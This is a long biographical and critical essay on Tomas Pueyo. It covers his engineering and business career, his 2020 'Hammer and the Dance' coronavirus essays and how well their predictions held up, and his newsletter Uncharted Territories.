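# Tomas Pueyo: from engineer and growth executive to writer of Uncharted Territories

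## Engineering degrees, a Stanford MBA and work in technology growth

Tomas Pueyo, born in Nantes in 1982, is a French-Spanish engineer who worked for about a decade in Silicon Valley technology companies before becoming a full-time writer. In March 2020, while working at an online education company and with no training in public health, he published essays on the coronavirus that drew tens of millions of readers. He has since built a newsletter, Uncharted Territories, on the same method of reading up on an unfamiliar subject and explaining it to general readers.

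### Madrid, Paris, Stanford

Pueyo grew up between France, Spain and Italy in a family of filmmakers, according to the author's note on AbeBooks. His father ran a company that made television commercials in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2020 Pueyo told Courtland Allen, host of the Indie Hackers podcast, that when his family discussed films at home, they talked about lines that made no sense and faults in the script, and hardly ever about the characters. Tan (2020), in *Tomas Pueyo, author of the hammer and dance strategy*, a podcast of Singapore's Straits Times, called him a "French-Spanish engineer", while Lashinsky and Morris (2020), in *The overnight coronavirus expert*, a Fortune newsletter, called him a Spaniard.

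Pueyo has two master's degrees in engineering, one from ICAI in Madrid and one from École Centrale Paris. He names the schools in *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, the post that launched the newsletter. Speakers' biographies mention both degrees but not the schools. Although the information comes from Pueyo himself, there is little reason to doubt it, since the claim is ordinary and easy to check.

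Pueyo then worked as a consultant. In *The Dawn of Magic*, Pueyo (2026) recalls reading the last Harry Potter book in three days while consulting full time, after finishing both engineering degrees. The book came out in July 2007, a year before he moved to the United States, which helps date the job. It is unclear which firm employed him. Some of the work concerned mergers and acquisitions, and Pueyo gives it a lot of credit. He explained to the entrepreneur Eric Ries, in *Out of the Crisis #21*, that a consultant on a deal has a few weeks to become expert in an unfamiliar industry, while the other side presents every figure to suit itself. The consultant therefore learns to distrust the numbers and look for what the other side can't hide. Pueyo told Allen more bluntly that the job was to look at bad data and work out the truth from the data alone.

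Pueyo's Stanford degree is the best-supported part of his education, because the university itself confirms it. *Tomás Pueyo, MBA ’10 on His Viral Post* (2020), an interview on the Stanford Graduate School of Business website, describes him as a 2010 graduate with a diploma in public management and a specialisation in behavioural psychology. The note on AbeBooks adds design, storytelling and scriptwriting to the subjects he studied there. The introduction to *The exponential growth of a pandemic*, an interview by the Philippine news site Rappler, wrongly calls him a "behavioral psychologist", when his specialisation was only part of a business degree.

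### What a growth executive does

After Stanford, Pueyo went into growth, which in a technology company means increasing users and revenue, mostly by measuring behaviour and testing changes to the product. For example, if many new visitors abandon the sign-up form, a growth team might show a shorter version to a random half of them and keep it if more people complete it. The team then works on the next place where people drop out. Pueyo says he designed thousands of such screens and tested them on real customers.

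By 2020 he was managing the people who did this. He told Allen that one of his two main duties was the roadmap, the list of what the company will build. This involved finding users' problems, ranking them by size and by how confident the team was about them, and then ranking possible solutions by cost and benefit. His other main duty was hiring and organising the team, which he regarded as his real product. He also dealt with strategic questions about competitors and where the industry was going. Someone else handled advertising. Pueyo called himself very bad at branding and said he wouldn't trust himself to write copy.

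The job also involves calculating exponential growth, which most people meet only at school. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage in each period, so it doubles at regular intervals. An app with 1,000 users that grows by 10% a week will have about 142,000 after a year. It gains 100 users in the first week, and someone who expected the same gain every week would forecast only 6,200. The app doubles roughly every seven weeks, so nearly half of the 142,000 users arrive in the last seven weeks of the year, and the app looks small for most of the time before that. At 20% a week, it would end the year with about 13 million users. People who work with these curves learn to look at the growth rate instead of the current size.

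Social games were an extreme case. Carless (2009) reported a talk by Hugh De Loayza, an executive at the games company Zynga, who said that such games were set apart by a "viral loop", in which players draw in other players, who draw in more. If each new player brings in more than one other, the audience grows without advertising, and if each brings in fewer than one, it dwindles. Infections spread by the same rule. Zynga had 15 to 20 million players a day at the time. Goldberg and Schifrin (2016) recount in *Zynga and the Launch of Farmville* that the company's farming game, FarmVille, reached a million daily users four days after its launch in June 2009 and 30 million within six months. Growing from one million to 30 million took about five doublings, or one every five weeks on average, which was much slower than growth in the first four days. Real growth never stays at the same percentage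 rate for long, because the supply of new people runs down.

Pueyo has said this background is why he saw the pandemic coming. "I think it's human not to understand exponential growth," he told Stanford GSB, adding that people who work in growth deal with such rates every day. He told Allen that building viral apps ten years earlier had given him an intuition for what would happen. This explanation is plausible, though he gave it after the event. But he also said in the Stanford interview that his own company and the rest of Silicon Valley felt little urgency early on, and few places have more growth specialists. Understanding exponential growth can't have been enough. He seems to agree, since when Allen asked why the first essay took off, he was most confident that luck had played a part.

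### Zynga, SigFig and Course Hero

Pueyo told Allen that he worked in video games for a few years, then at a financial technology company that helped people invest, and then in education. He went into games to learn how to make products, because he thought a game has to be really compelling or people stop playing. The name of the games company, Zynga, comes from Infoshare's conference biography, *Tomás Pueyo*, and fits what he told Allen.

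Zynga gave its games away on Facebook and sold virtual goods inside them. Speller (2012), in *The Business and Dynamics of Free-To-Play Social-Casual Game Apps*, put this business at several billion dollars across the industry. Pueyo can't take credit for Zynga's take-off, because FarmVille appeared a year before he finished his MBA. His work there is hard to establish. The Infoshare biography credits him with "significantly increasing headcount, revenue, and user engagement" in roles at Zynga and SigFig, but it doesn't separate the two employers or give any figures, dates or product names. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed this.

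Product Hunt's *Tomas Pueyo*, a profile page on a site where people show off new products, lists him as "VP Growth, SigFig". SigFig was an investment company that sold online portfolio management. Pueyo joined Product Hunt in October 2015 and listed his book there two years later, so he probably held the post at some time in those years. But members write their own profiles, and the title doesn't show what he achieved in the job.

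The 2017 author's note makes a grander claim, that he had designed and marketed products for hundreds of millions of customers in entertainment, finance and media. Entertainment and finance match Zynga and SigFig, but the career he described to Allen includes no media employer. Zynga's audience alone could account for most of the hundreds of millions, in which case the number reflects the size of his employers.

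Pueyo's job at Course Hero is much better documented. MIT Technology Review's *How to make sense of all the information about coronavirus* (2020) introduced him as the company's vice president of growth, and Stanford GSB gave the same title. Lashinsky and Morris wrote that he ran strategy there, which is compatible with the duties he described. The only start date, November 2018, comes from a hostile article, The Post Millennial's *COVID-19 alarmist stood to profit from lockdown with his online learning company*. The outlet had no obvious motive to get the month wrong, and the date fits the other evidence, but no second source confirms it.

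Course Hero ran a website where students shared study notes, past exams and other material for particular courses. Students could pay for access or earn it by uploading documents, so those without money could use it too. The company also offered a service for asking questions, and Pueyo's explanation of it to Allen illustrates how he thinks about a product. He said that about a quarter of students have children and many have jobs. Such a student has a little money but no time, can't get to a professor's office hours, knows nobody on campus, and has perhaps one two-hour slot a week to study, so she needs the answer during that slot.

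He thought the whole business rested on one insight: "People don't want to pay to learn. People want to pay to graduate." He reasoned that learning is free online, yet Americans pay tens of thousands of dollars for college, so they must be buying something else. He took his evidence from the book *The Elephant in the Brain*. If employers paid for knowledge, each year of study should add a similar amount to a salary, but a large part of the gain comes with finishing the degree. He concluded that the diploma proves its holder can follow instructions, sit still for years and solve problems without much help. Economists call this signalling and disagree about how much of a degree's value it explains, but Pueyo presented the strong version as settled. The theory also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells help with passing exams.

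It is unclear how much Pueyo achieved at Course Hero. The Harry Walker Agency, a speakers' agency, described him as "currently leading a billion-dollar business inside Course Hero", and Infoshare credited him with leading the company's expansion. Allen called Course Hero as a whole a unicorn, meaning a private start-up worth at least a billion dollars, and said it had 20 million registered students. The agency most likely applied the whole company's valuation to the part Pueyo ran. No revenue figure from Course Hero supports the idea that his part earned a billion dollars. Infoshare makes a similar claim about a valuation at Ankorstore, a later employer.

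### Stories as problems

Pueyo was also writing throughout this period. His book *The Star Wars Rings*, published on 19 September 2017 under the name Tomas Pueyo Brochard, argues that every Star Wars film follows an old narrative pattern called ring structure, in which the second half of a story mirrors the first. Others had already applied the idea to the films, as a review on the book's AbeBooks page mentions. Pueyo tried to explain it to people who had never heard of it, and the book also serves as a course in scriptwriting.

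In *Three Generations Of Rings*, a guest post on a site for Star Wars collectors, Pueyo Brochard examines the story of Anakin Skywalker, the boy who becomes Darth Vader. Anakin falls to the dark side over the first three episodes because he fears losing his family, then returns to the light over the next three out of love for his son. He loses his mother in the middle of the first trilogy and finds his son in the middle of the second. Each trilogy opens with a film in which a Sith kills a mentor, and each ends with Anakin turning on a powerful ally.

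The parallels are real, but not all of them form a ring. In a ring, the end of the first trilogy would match the beginning of the second, but the dead mentors and betrayed allies come in the same order both times, which is repetition. The long arc from light to dark to light does form a ring. Six films also contain so many deaths and quarrels that anyone looking for pairs will find some. To Pueyo's credit, the book included a harder test. It came out three months before *The Last Jedi* reached cinemas and forecast what would happen to Rey, Luke and Kylo Ren. The praise on the bookshop's page is weaker evidence, because some of it comes from the site that ran his guest posts and some from a person with the same name as his wife.

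By 2020 he had simplified the theory. He told Allen that stories are problem-solving. The first half sets out a problem, usually a flaw that keeps the main character from reaching a goal. At the midpoint, the character has the key insight and sees the flaw for the first time. The character struggles with that insight in the second half, and the story resolves when the character accepts it. The symmetry between problem and solution produces the ring, and Pueyo finds the same shape in each act, scene and even shot.

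Pueyo also tried to explain why people like stories built this way. He complained that most manuals are recipes that tell a writer what to put on page 25 but never why. His own explanation is evolutionary. He argued that learning from someone else's experience takes almost no effort and can save a life, so people who listened well did better. But listeners have to understand the problem first, or they can't tell whether the solution is worth remembering. He offered this as his impression of the research he had read and cited no particular study, so it is probably best taken as a reasonable guess.

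He made the same argument in a TEDx talk, which Lashinsky and Morris also mention. The Harry Walker Agency says more than 300,000 people have seen it. In one scene he plays a caveman who gathers the children round to hear about hunting, then opens a laptop and shows them PowerPoint slides full of data and solutions. Pueyo thinks nearly all presentations go wrong in this way, by starting with the answer. He applied the same rule at work. In his view, a product roadmap should begin with the customer's problem and get to features later, and a pitch to investors should go from the market and its pain point to the insight, and only then to the company, the team and the money it needs.

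Pueyo also wrote articles on how to become the best in the world at something and how to write and deliver a funny speech. He says that several went viral by the standards of the time. He had more than 500 unpublished pages as well, about 200 of them drafts of blog posts and the rest from an unfinished book on automation, AI, inequality and how they would affect politics. His most successful article before the pandemic had about 250,000 views by the figure he gave Ries, or 200,000 by the one he gave Stanford GSB. When a friend in Paris asked him to put his notes on the coronavirus in one place, the most he dreamed of was matching that number.

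## The 2020 coronavirus essays: argument, readership and later record

In mid-February 2020 Pueyo saw the investor Paul Graham and others tweeting about a new virus, looked up the numbers and began posting what he found on Facebook. His main source was Worldometers, a website with daily case counts. He told Ries that travellers, particularly from Italy, were carrying the virus around the world, and that by the end of the month more than 60 countries had cases. One or two health systems might contain an outbreak, as China and South Korea seemed to be doing, but all 60 were very unlikely to.

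He also wanted to know how deadly the virus was, and many people distrusted China's figures. So he divided deaths by confirmed cases in several places and compared the results. The ratio was about 0.6% in South Korea, 0.9% in the parts of China where hospitals coped, and 5% in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, where they were overwhelmed. For flu in the United States it was 0.13%. The figures from separate governments were consistent, so he decided that the Chinese ones were usable. This was a sensible check. He also concluded from it that the virus kills far more of its patients once hospitals are full, and the rest of his argument depends on that. But confirmed cases leave out everyone who never took a test, so the risk of dying from an infection was probably lower than these ratios suggest.

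### "Why You Must Act Now"

"Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now" appeared on Medium on 10 March. Pueyo wrote it alone, mostly from his Facebook posts, for people who had to decide whether to close offices or whole cities. One chart showed cases outside China. Only Italy, Iran and South Korea were clearly visible, and every other country was bunched in the bottom corner. Pueyo predicted that those countries would soon join the other three. Nine days later, Spain, Germany, France and the United States each had more cases than Italy had when it locked down.

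The essay's other main point was the harm done by delay. In the sequel, *Coronavirus: The Hammer and the Dance*, Pueyo (2020) recalled that acting a day earlier could cut total cases by 40%. That figure looks high. If cases double every three days, acting a day earlier cuts them by about 21%, and a 40% cut would require cases to grow by two-thirds every day. But even when cases double every three days, a week's delay makes an outbreak five times as large, which is enough to support his argument.

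Pueyo usually posted an article once and left it. He promoted this essay on all his networks and ended it by telling readers that sharing it could save lives, a line he knew would make it spread. For two or three days his phone buzzed every few seconds. By 3 April, when he spoke to MIT Technology Review, the essay had passed 40 million views.

The coronavirus articles together received about 60 million views and were translated into more than 40 languages. Ries introduced "The Hammer and the Dance" as an article that 50 million people had read, which can't be right, because the first essay accounts for 40 million of the 60 million views. All these totals come from Pueyo, who took them from Medium's statistics and from newspapers that ran translations. A view only means that someone opened the page, so the number of people who finished either essay will be much lower.

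### Three ways to respond

By the following weekend several governments had acted, and the debate had moved from whether to worry to what to do. Pueyo appeared on British television that Friday with John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. In Pueyo's account, Edmunds wanted to wait and tighten measures gradually. Pueyo put his head in his hands on air. He then spent several days writing "The Hammer and the Dance" with about a dozen volunteers. The essay came out on 19–20 March and compared three options.

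The first option was to do nothing. If 75% of Americans catch the virus and 4% of those infected die, the toll is about 10 million. If only 25% catch it and 0.6% of those infected die, the toll is about 500,000. Pueyo expected a toll between the two. The higher figure is 20 times the lower one, mostly because the fatality rates differ by a factor of nearly seven, while the infection rates differ by a factor of three.

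He got to 4% by reasoning that about 5% of cases need intensive care and that most of those patients die without it. The United States had about 50,000 intensive-care beds and could perhaps double that, far short of what an unchecked epidemic would need. Patients with other conditions would die too. Some 4 million Americans enter intensive care each year and 500,000 of them die. If a shortage of beds raised the share who die to half, there would be 1.5 million more deaths in a year.

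The 4% comes from counted cases, but Pueyo applied it to everyone who catches the virus, including people who never feel ill. In *Wie wir COVID-19 unter Kontrolle bekommen* ("How we get Covid-19 under control"), a German interior ministry paper from the same month, outside scientists advising the ministry assumed that 1.2% of all infected people would die with good hospital care and 2% if hospitals had to ration it. At 2%, Pueyo's upper figure of 10 million becomes 5 million. His lower figure was too low, since more than a million Americans died of Covid over the next three years despite lockdowns and vaccines. Still, no plausible number within his range makes doing nothing look acceptable.

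The second option was mitigation, which means slowing the epidemic to lower its peak while accepting that much of the population will catch the virus. Pueyo used a chart from a report by Imperial College London in which even the toughest mitigation left British intensive care overwhelmed for months. He wrote that this would raise the fatality rate at least tenfold, although the two fatality rates he gave differ by less than sevenfold. He also attacked the hope of herd immunity, the idea that the virus stops spreading once enough people have recovered from it, because that works only if the virus doesn't change much, and each of hundreds of millions of infections would be a chance for it to change.

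Suppression, his third option and the one he recommended, means pushing R below 1 so that infections fall to a low level. R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Pueyo ran an online epidemic calculator for the United States, starting from about 32,000 true cases, and cut R to 0.62. The first wave then killed about 3,000 people. With R at 0.98 it killed 15,000. (His caption says he used a fatality rate of 0.6% and his main text says 0.9%, but the toll stays in the thousands either way.)

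Governments hesitated because suppression seemed only to postpone the deaths while wrecking the economy. In the best part of the essay, Pueyo replied that they were ignoring the value of time. A few weeks of delay would let a country build up testing, train contact tracers, make masks and ventilators, teach people to keep their distance and find out which measures work. Doctors might also find a treatment. He mentioned chloroquine, which turned out not to help, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular drug. He argued that a country should prefer to face a threat later if it doesn't yet understand it, and the arrival of vaccines within nine months supports this.

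### The hammer, the dance and R

The name describes a short, strict lockdown, the hammer, followed by a long period of lighter measures, the dance. Without any measures, the virus had an R between 2 and 3. The hammer was meant to bring R as close to zero as possible. Pueyo cited an estimate that R in Wuhan had fallen from 3.9 to 0.32, and thought 0.5 or 0.6 might be enough elsewhere. During the dance, R could rise again as long as it stayed just below 1.

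The two phases need different targets for R. If 1,000 people have the virus, the fifth round of infection produces about 98,000 new cases at an R of 2.5, 590 at 0.9 and 78 at 0.6. A low R clears an outbreak quickly, while an R of 0.9 only keeps a small outbreak small. It therefore makes sense to use harsh measures briefly and then switch to less disruptive ones.

Pueyo explained the cheap measures by dividing the average of 2.5 infections that each patient causes across the days of the illness. Some occur before the person has symptoms, more while the person feels ill but is still going about, and few once the person is isolated in hospital. Testing contacts finds people in the first stage, isolating people at the first cough prevents most infections in the second, and masks and hand-washing lower the risk throughout. A government would need to keep people apart only if these measures left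 R above 1, and it should then begin with inexpensive steps such as banning large events.

Pueyo wanted politicians to list every measure, estimate how much each lowers R and what it costs, and choose the cheapest set that keeps R under 1. He ranked features on a product roadmap the same way. He had no real numbers, and he labelled his chart of costs and benefits as made up.

Pueyo's method was sound, but *Responding to the COVID-19 crisis*, a 2021 comparison of Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden, suggests that governments never really got the numbers the method required. With the possible exception of Germany, the four countries lacked the means to test measures separately. The article also warns that constantly loosening and tightening restrictions makes it hard to get people to comply, and it lists "hammer and dance" among the ideas that "seemed simple but were easy to misunderstand".

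### The quarrel with Imperial College

Pueyo used the Imperial report to argue against mitigation but rejected its analysis of suppression. In its model, heavy social distancing lasted from the end of March to the end of August, and a large new peak followed. A politician would see five months of ruin followed by the same deaths. Pueyo objected that the model left out contact tracing, travel restrictions and the effect of big crowds. South Korea had used testing and tracing to control a serious outbreak in weeks, without ordering people to stay home.

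The disagreement was therefore about whether Western countries could trace contacts well enough to prevent a second peak. Pueyo was right that the model left out contact tracing, which had worked in Asia. But according to *Responding to the COVID-19 crisis*, rising case numbers overwhelmed the tracing systems in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden, and a model without effective tracing described much of Europe fairly well.

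### Weeks, not months

Pueyo's main evidence that a lockdown would take "weeks, not months" was Hubei, where there were very few new diagnoses within seven weeks. But a fall in cases doesn't by itself end a lockdown. Wuhan was still locked down when he wrote, eight weeks after its lockdown began, and didn't reopen until 8 April, after eleven weeks. South Korea was a poor guide to the length of lockdowns because it never had a general one. It had also started with the testing and contact-tracing capacity that Europe was hoping to build.

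Germany fits the forecast fairly well. It closed bars and theatres on 16 March, announced common national rules on 22 March and partly reopened after 4 May, about six or seven weeks later. Britain doesn't fit, because its lockdown began on 23 March and it didn't partly reopen until 4 July, nearly 15 weeks later. The Netherlands brought its first wave down with what *Responding to the COVID-19 crisis* calls a "lockdown light", in which most shops stayed open, so a full hammer wasn't always necessary. Pueyo later told Ries that most Western countries with a heavy hammer had needed seven to 12 weeks, which he still counted as a matter of weeks.

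His forecast of life afterwards was less accurate. "The Hammer and the Dance" said that the dance would not keep people at home for months and that life would probably be close to normal. Life in Europe was something like that in the summer of 2020. The Netherlands reopened bars and gyms, but crisis measures returned in late autumn, and the second wave led to the complete lockdown the country had avoided in spring. England locked down again in November and in January. By the time he spoke to Ries, Pueyo was saying that the old normal would never come back.

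One reason the dance failed so often is that holding R just under 1 saves money but leaves almost no room for mistakes. If R rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and each round of infection takes four days, as the BMI paper assumed, cases double about every 15 days. Few people would notice the change in their own lives, and a government that waits until hospitals are full will have let cases double several times.

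The hammer could fail in poorer countries. Pueyo told Ries that cases had kept rising during strict lockdowns in Peru and India, where fewer people can work from home and many need each day's wages to eat. He concluded that what worked for Western countries might not work there. *Peru is heading towards a dangerous new populism* (2020) reported more than 350,000 cases and at least 13,000 deaths in Peru by July, after a swift lockdown and a month in which the economy was 40% smaller than a year earlier. Pueyo had listed richer countries' successes in his essay but written little about this risk.

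In late 2023, Pueyo wrote in *Uncharted Territories* that his predictions had been "quite accurate", and added that he had learned how easy it is to lie to ourselves. Nobody else appears to have scored them one by one. He was right about the spread of the virus, the danger to hospitals and that democracies could push R below 1. He was too optimistic about how long some lockdowns would last and badly wrong about the months that followed. "Quite accurate" fairly describes the first essay but overstates the accuracy of the second.

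Pueyo's warning about mutation is harder to judge. Critics told him in 2020 that the virus was not changing fast enough to escape immunity, and he accepted the correction in both interviews. New variants then emerged, and by the Omicron wave of late 2021 many people were catching Covid a second time. His original fear of a recurring disease was more accurate than his retraction, although vaccines and earlier infections made the later waves much less deadly than he had feared.

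### Influence on governments

The Harry Walker Agency says that governments around the world followed the strategy and that Germany, Bulgaria and Peru publicly endorsed it. The claim is easiest to check for Germany. The BMI paper recommends strict suppression followed by testing and isolation, and it calls the first stage "The Hammer", in English, within a German sentence. Press reports said that one of its scenarios was called "Hammer and Dance", with 12,000 deaths compared with 1.2 million in the worst case. The phrase almost certainly came from Pueyo, since the ministry received the paper on 22 March, days after his essay came out.

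That isn't an endorsement by Germany. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) said in an answer to questions in parliament, *Strategiepapier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat*, that the paper had fed into its discussions without prejudging any decision. A year later, in a second answer, *Internes Corona-Papier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat*, it said it had neither approved the paper nor adopted it as its own. By then newspapers were accusing the ministry of having pressed scientists for frightening scenarios, so the government had a reason to distance itself from the paper. Bastasin (2020), in *Covid-19*, a policy brief from Luiss university in Rome, had presented what seems to be the same document as the analysis behind the German government's reaction.

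The dates support the government's version, at least for the first lockdown. Germany announced its common restrictions on the day the paper arrived, and its states had begun closing schools on 13 March. Pueyo's words reached people advising a ministry, which is remarkable for someone who worked at a homework-help company, but they can't have caused earlier decisions.

The agency names no official or document for Bulgaria or Peru, so its claim remains unconfirmed. Peru's president announced the lockdown on 15 March, before "The Hammer and the Dance" existed. The government could have praised the strategy later, but it didn't get the idea of locking down from that essay. Britain began to change course on 16 March, also too early for the essay to have been the cause, and *Responding to the COVID-19 crisis* credits the Imperial report with forcing the change. Pueyo says much the same in his own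 essay.

The first essay could have had an effect through its readers instead. Pueyo told Ries that movement in Western countries fell sharply after 10 March, the day it appeared, but conceded that this might be a coincidence. The timing can't show that the essay kept people home, because in the same few days the United States announced a travel ban, the NBA suspended its season and Tom Hanks said he had the virus. Many people who shared the essay were probably already worried. A better test would compare similar places where the essay arrived at different times, perhaps because of a late translation, and see whether movement fell sooner where people read it earlier.

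### The missing training

Pueyo had no training in epidemiology. He told MIT Technology Review that he was nobody and that readers should check his arguments rather than listen to him, which was why he gave his data and sources. When people told him to leave the subject to epidemiologists, he asked which ones, since they disagreed. He also said that several epidemiologists had written to say they learned from him, and he collected their endorsements in a separate article.

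This is only a partial answer, because very few of the millions who opened the essays could have checked a spreadsheet about fatality rates. Publishing his sources did let experts look for mistakes, and some found them. But disagreement among experts doesn't make an outsider's choice between them reliable. Aaron Ginn came up in the same interview. He had used data in a long Medium article to argue that the response to the virus was overblown, and Medium took the article down as misinformation.

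Pueyo's lack of training sometimes showed. He told Ries that the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board, proved that at least 0.7% or 0.8% of infected people die. Cruise passengers are much older than the general population, so the ship's death rate was more likely an overestimate than a minimum. But unlike most commentators on either side, he said what would change his mind. The examples he gave Ries included a fatality rate near 0.1% and proof that a country could shield its old people for years.

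His best defence was that his job had taught him to decide quickly from bad data, while many epidemiologists were used to studying outbreaks after they had ended. He admitted that such judgements would be less accurate but thought they were easier to act on. Giving up some accuracy made sense in the first essay, because closing offices a week too early did far less harm than closing them a week too late. It made less sense for the forecast of "weeks, not months", because people were planning their lives around it.

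## The founding, business and subjects of Uncharted Territories

The coronavirus essays left Pueyo with 70,000 Twitter followers and a mailing list of tens of thousands. Substack, whose software lets writers send newsletters and charge for them, offered to support him if he started one, and a few months later, in May 2021, he launched Uncharted Territories. Everyone who had joined the mailing list over the previous year received the free articles automatically, so he had a large audience from the first day.

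He also had 500 pages of drafts, including the beginnings of a couple of hundred articles. In the launch post, Pueyo said he had taken the success of the essays as a hint that he should write about these subjects, but had never found "the time, reason, or guts". He wanted to predict the large trends of the coming decades and help readers prepare for them. He expected that nation-states would gradually become irrelevant, Bitcoin would replace gold, remote work would do to office workers what offshoring had done to factory workers, and some people alive today would live forever. Hardly any of these predictions has a date, so it is difficult to tell when one has failed.

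Most weeks, Pueyo would publish a free article and a premium article that only paying subscribers could read. He would use the premium article either to go deeper into the same theme or to try out more radical ideas. Paying subscribers could also vote on future topics and join monthly conversations. Pueyo has since combined free and premium writing in single posts. *GeoHistory Dispatch* (Pueyo, 2026), published in July 2026, contains 14 short items, the first four of them free.

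### Ankorstore and the move to full-time writing

In the launch post, Pueyo wrote that he had been a vice president of product and growth "until last year", meaning 2020. He later returned to company work. Infoshare credits him with "leading Ankorstore to a $2B Series C valuation", a Series C being a later round of investment in a start-up. Ankorstore runs an online marketplace where independent shops buy stock from brands. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, dates the round to January 2022 and puts it at $283 million. In a job advertisement written after that round, Ankorstore said the new head of design would report to "our CPO Tomás", the chief product officer. The advertisement gives no surname, but together with the Infoshare biography it is good evidence that Pueyo held the post in early 2022.

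His start date is less certain. The only source is *Tomas Pueyo Brochard Bio, Wiki, Age, Family, Wife, Chief Product Officer*, a web page that gives the date as November 2021. It also gives him two birth years and lists him as a woman, so it deserves little trust. If the date is right, he had been at Ankorstore for about two months when the round closed, and the investors were mostly investing in a business other people had built.

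Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a blogger on technology and business who attended one of Pueyo's seminars, still called him a "technology executive and consultant" in March 2022. Pueyo had left that work by December 2023, when his review of the newsletter, *2023 and 2024* (Pueyo, 2023), told readers that he wrote full time, employed nobody and had taken an 80% cut in income to do it. He made this claim while asking readers to buy gift subscriptions, and he didn't say what he had earned before, but a cut of that size is plausible for someone who gave up an executive's pay.

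### Subscribers and readers

Pueyo had 44,000 free subscribers in late 2022 and over 80,000 a year later, a rise of about 82%. In June 2026, the date of the newest count available, he advertised "over 111,000 subscribers" on the home page, which means the list had grown by about 14% a year since late 2023. If it had kept growing at the 2023 rate, he would have had more than 350,000. A post from the end of 2024 called "100,000 Gifts" may mark when the list reached 100,000. If so, it grew by about 25% in 2024 and has grown by only 7% a year since.

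These counts may not be comparable, because the first two are for the free version of the newsletter, while the home page figure doesn't separate free readers from paying ones. If the newest figure includes paying readers and the older ones don't, growth has been even lower than 14%. Pueyo doesn't seem to have published the number of paying subscribers, which matters most for his income.

His readers seem unusually attentive. Pueyo (2021) reported that 45% of free subscribers and 75% of paying subscribers opened the emails sent to them, compared with Substack averages that he had heard were about 30% and 70%. In 2023, his Twitter threads appeared on screens about 350 million times, and people read his articles 5 million times, an eighth of the views he reported for his first coronavirus essay.

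Pueyo's news articles attract the most readers. In 2021 about 400,000 people read his article on the Delta variant of the coronavirus and 200,000 read one on Omicron, while a popular essay on China reached 100,000. He wrote that he tried to avoid the news, even though it made the newsletter grow faster, because it distracts people from what matters in the long run. He has since made exceptions, and the 2025 page of Uncharted Territories' *Sitemap* lists four articles on Israel's war with Iran and two on the German elections.

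### How the subjects connect

Uncharted Territories is about the future, but many of its essays are about rivers and mountains. Pueyo includes them because he thinks geography used to determine most of history and technology has been taking over that role for centuries, with the internet as the latest stage. He expects readers who understand how much geography once decided to see how much is about to change. He calls the whole series "History Moves to the Cloud" and labels essays that explain the history of countries and cities by their geography "GeoHistory". A separate group of articles teaches skills he thinks readers will need as the world changes, such as negotiating, giving feedback and changing people's beliefs.

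Transport links many of the other subjects. Pueyo argues that cheap transport decided which villages became great cities, and he applies the same reasoning to space. SpaceX's large rocket, Starship, should cut the cost of reaching low orbit enough to allow businesses there that are now impossible. He could find no comparable way to make money in deep space, so he expects rich people to pay for the first settlements on Mars. His work on climate also grew out of geography. After reading about ancient megafloods, he proposed flooding parts of the world with seawater.

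Pueyo has sometimes changed his mind. When he launched the newsletter, he called global warming a "social organization issue". By the end of 2023 he was arguing that solar energy solves it, and the summary of his beliefs on the newsletter's About page leaves out the earlier line.

The series on sex fits less well. Pueyo defends it by saying that thought drives everything people do, evolution shaped thought, and reproduction is one of the two main forces in evolution. That argument would justify covering almost any subject. He admitted that the series made some readers uncomfortable but said a majority had asked him to continue.

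### Why warm countries are poorer

Pueyo's September 2025 GeoHistory essay, "Why Warm Countries Are Poorer", is a good example of how he works. He begins with the familiar pattern that countries near the equator tend to be poorer, then goes through the usual explanations. Heat makes people less productive. According to figures he collected, each extra degree Celsius goes with 8.5% less income per person, and temperature accounts for 23% of the differences between countries. Humidity makes the heat worse because sweat can't cool the body when the air is full of water. Malaria and other diseases thrive in the same conditions.

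He is less impressed by explanations based on colonialism. Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan were colonies for long periods and are rich, while Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only five years, is very poor. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue, more subtly, that Europeans died in large numbers in hot colonies, so instead of settling there they set up institutions designed to extract wealth. Pueyo objects that the death rates they use come from before the main colonisation of Africa. He adds that even if they are right, climate is still the original cause.

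He then asks why humans, who evolved in Africa, cope so badly with African heat. He answers that they evolved in the highlands, where it is mild all year, and that people in hot countries still tend to live high up. Lisbon gets hotter in summer than Nairobi, where the temperature changes little over the year. Bogotá, at 2,600 metres, is 14 degrees cooler than Barranquilla on the Colombian coast.

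Mountains bring relief from heat and disease, but people there trade less because roads are expensive and rivers aren't navigable. People in valleys that have little contact develop their own customs and distrust each other, which leads to conflict and makes good institutions harder to build. People in hot countries therefore have to choose between poverty from heat and disease in the lowlands and poverty from isolation and conflict in the highlands. Pueyo thinks people in Latin America and much of Africa chose the highlands, while those in South and East Asia mostly chose the lowlands. He recommends air conditioning and mosquito control for the lowlands and much more spending on transport in the mountains.

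The argument is ingenious, and debates about colonial guilt benefit from a question that leads to something practical. But Pueyo says mountains are crucial to explaining most of the pattern and never estimates how large their effect is. If his 8.5% figure were entirely cause and effect, living 14 degrees cooler would make people about three and a half times richer. For highland countries to stay poor, mountains would have to cancel most of that gain. Perhaps they do, but maps can't establish that. The theory is also hard to test against examples of countries, since it accounts for poverty in hot places whether they are high or low.

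Pueyo called the theory ground-breaking and said he had asked two AI chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, and both had answered that it was new. One reader replied that chatbots tend to repeat the assumptions in a question. Searching the economic literature or emailing an economist who studies geography would have been a better check.

### The argument about India

Scott Alexander discussed the theory on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Links For October 2025*. He found it "far more thoughtful than most attempts at this question" but doubted Pueyo's answer to the objection that India and Cambodia produced great empires despite being hot and not mountainous. Pueyo had replied that they were rich only in total and always poor per person.

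Alexander thought this answer failed because before the Industrial Revolution every country was poor per person. Suppose a valley doubles its harvest. Families can feed more children, and after some generations there are twice as many people, each eating about as much as before. Economists call this a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. Success in such an economy leads to a dense population, and by that measure India did extremely well.

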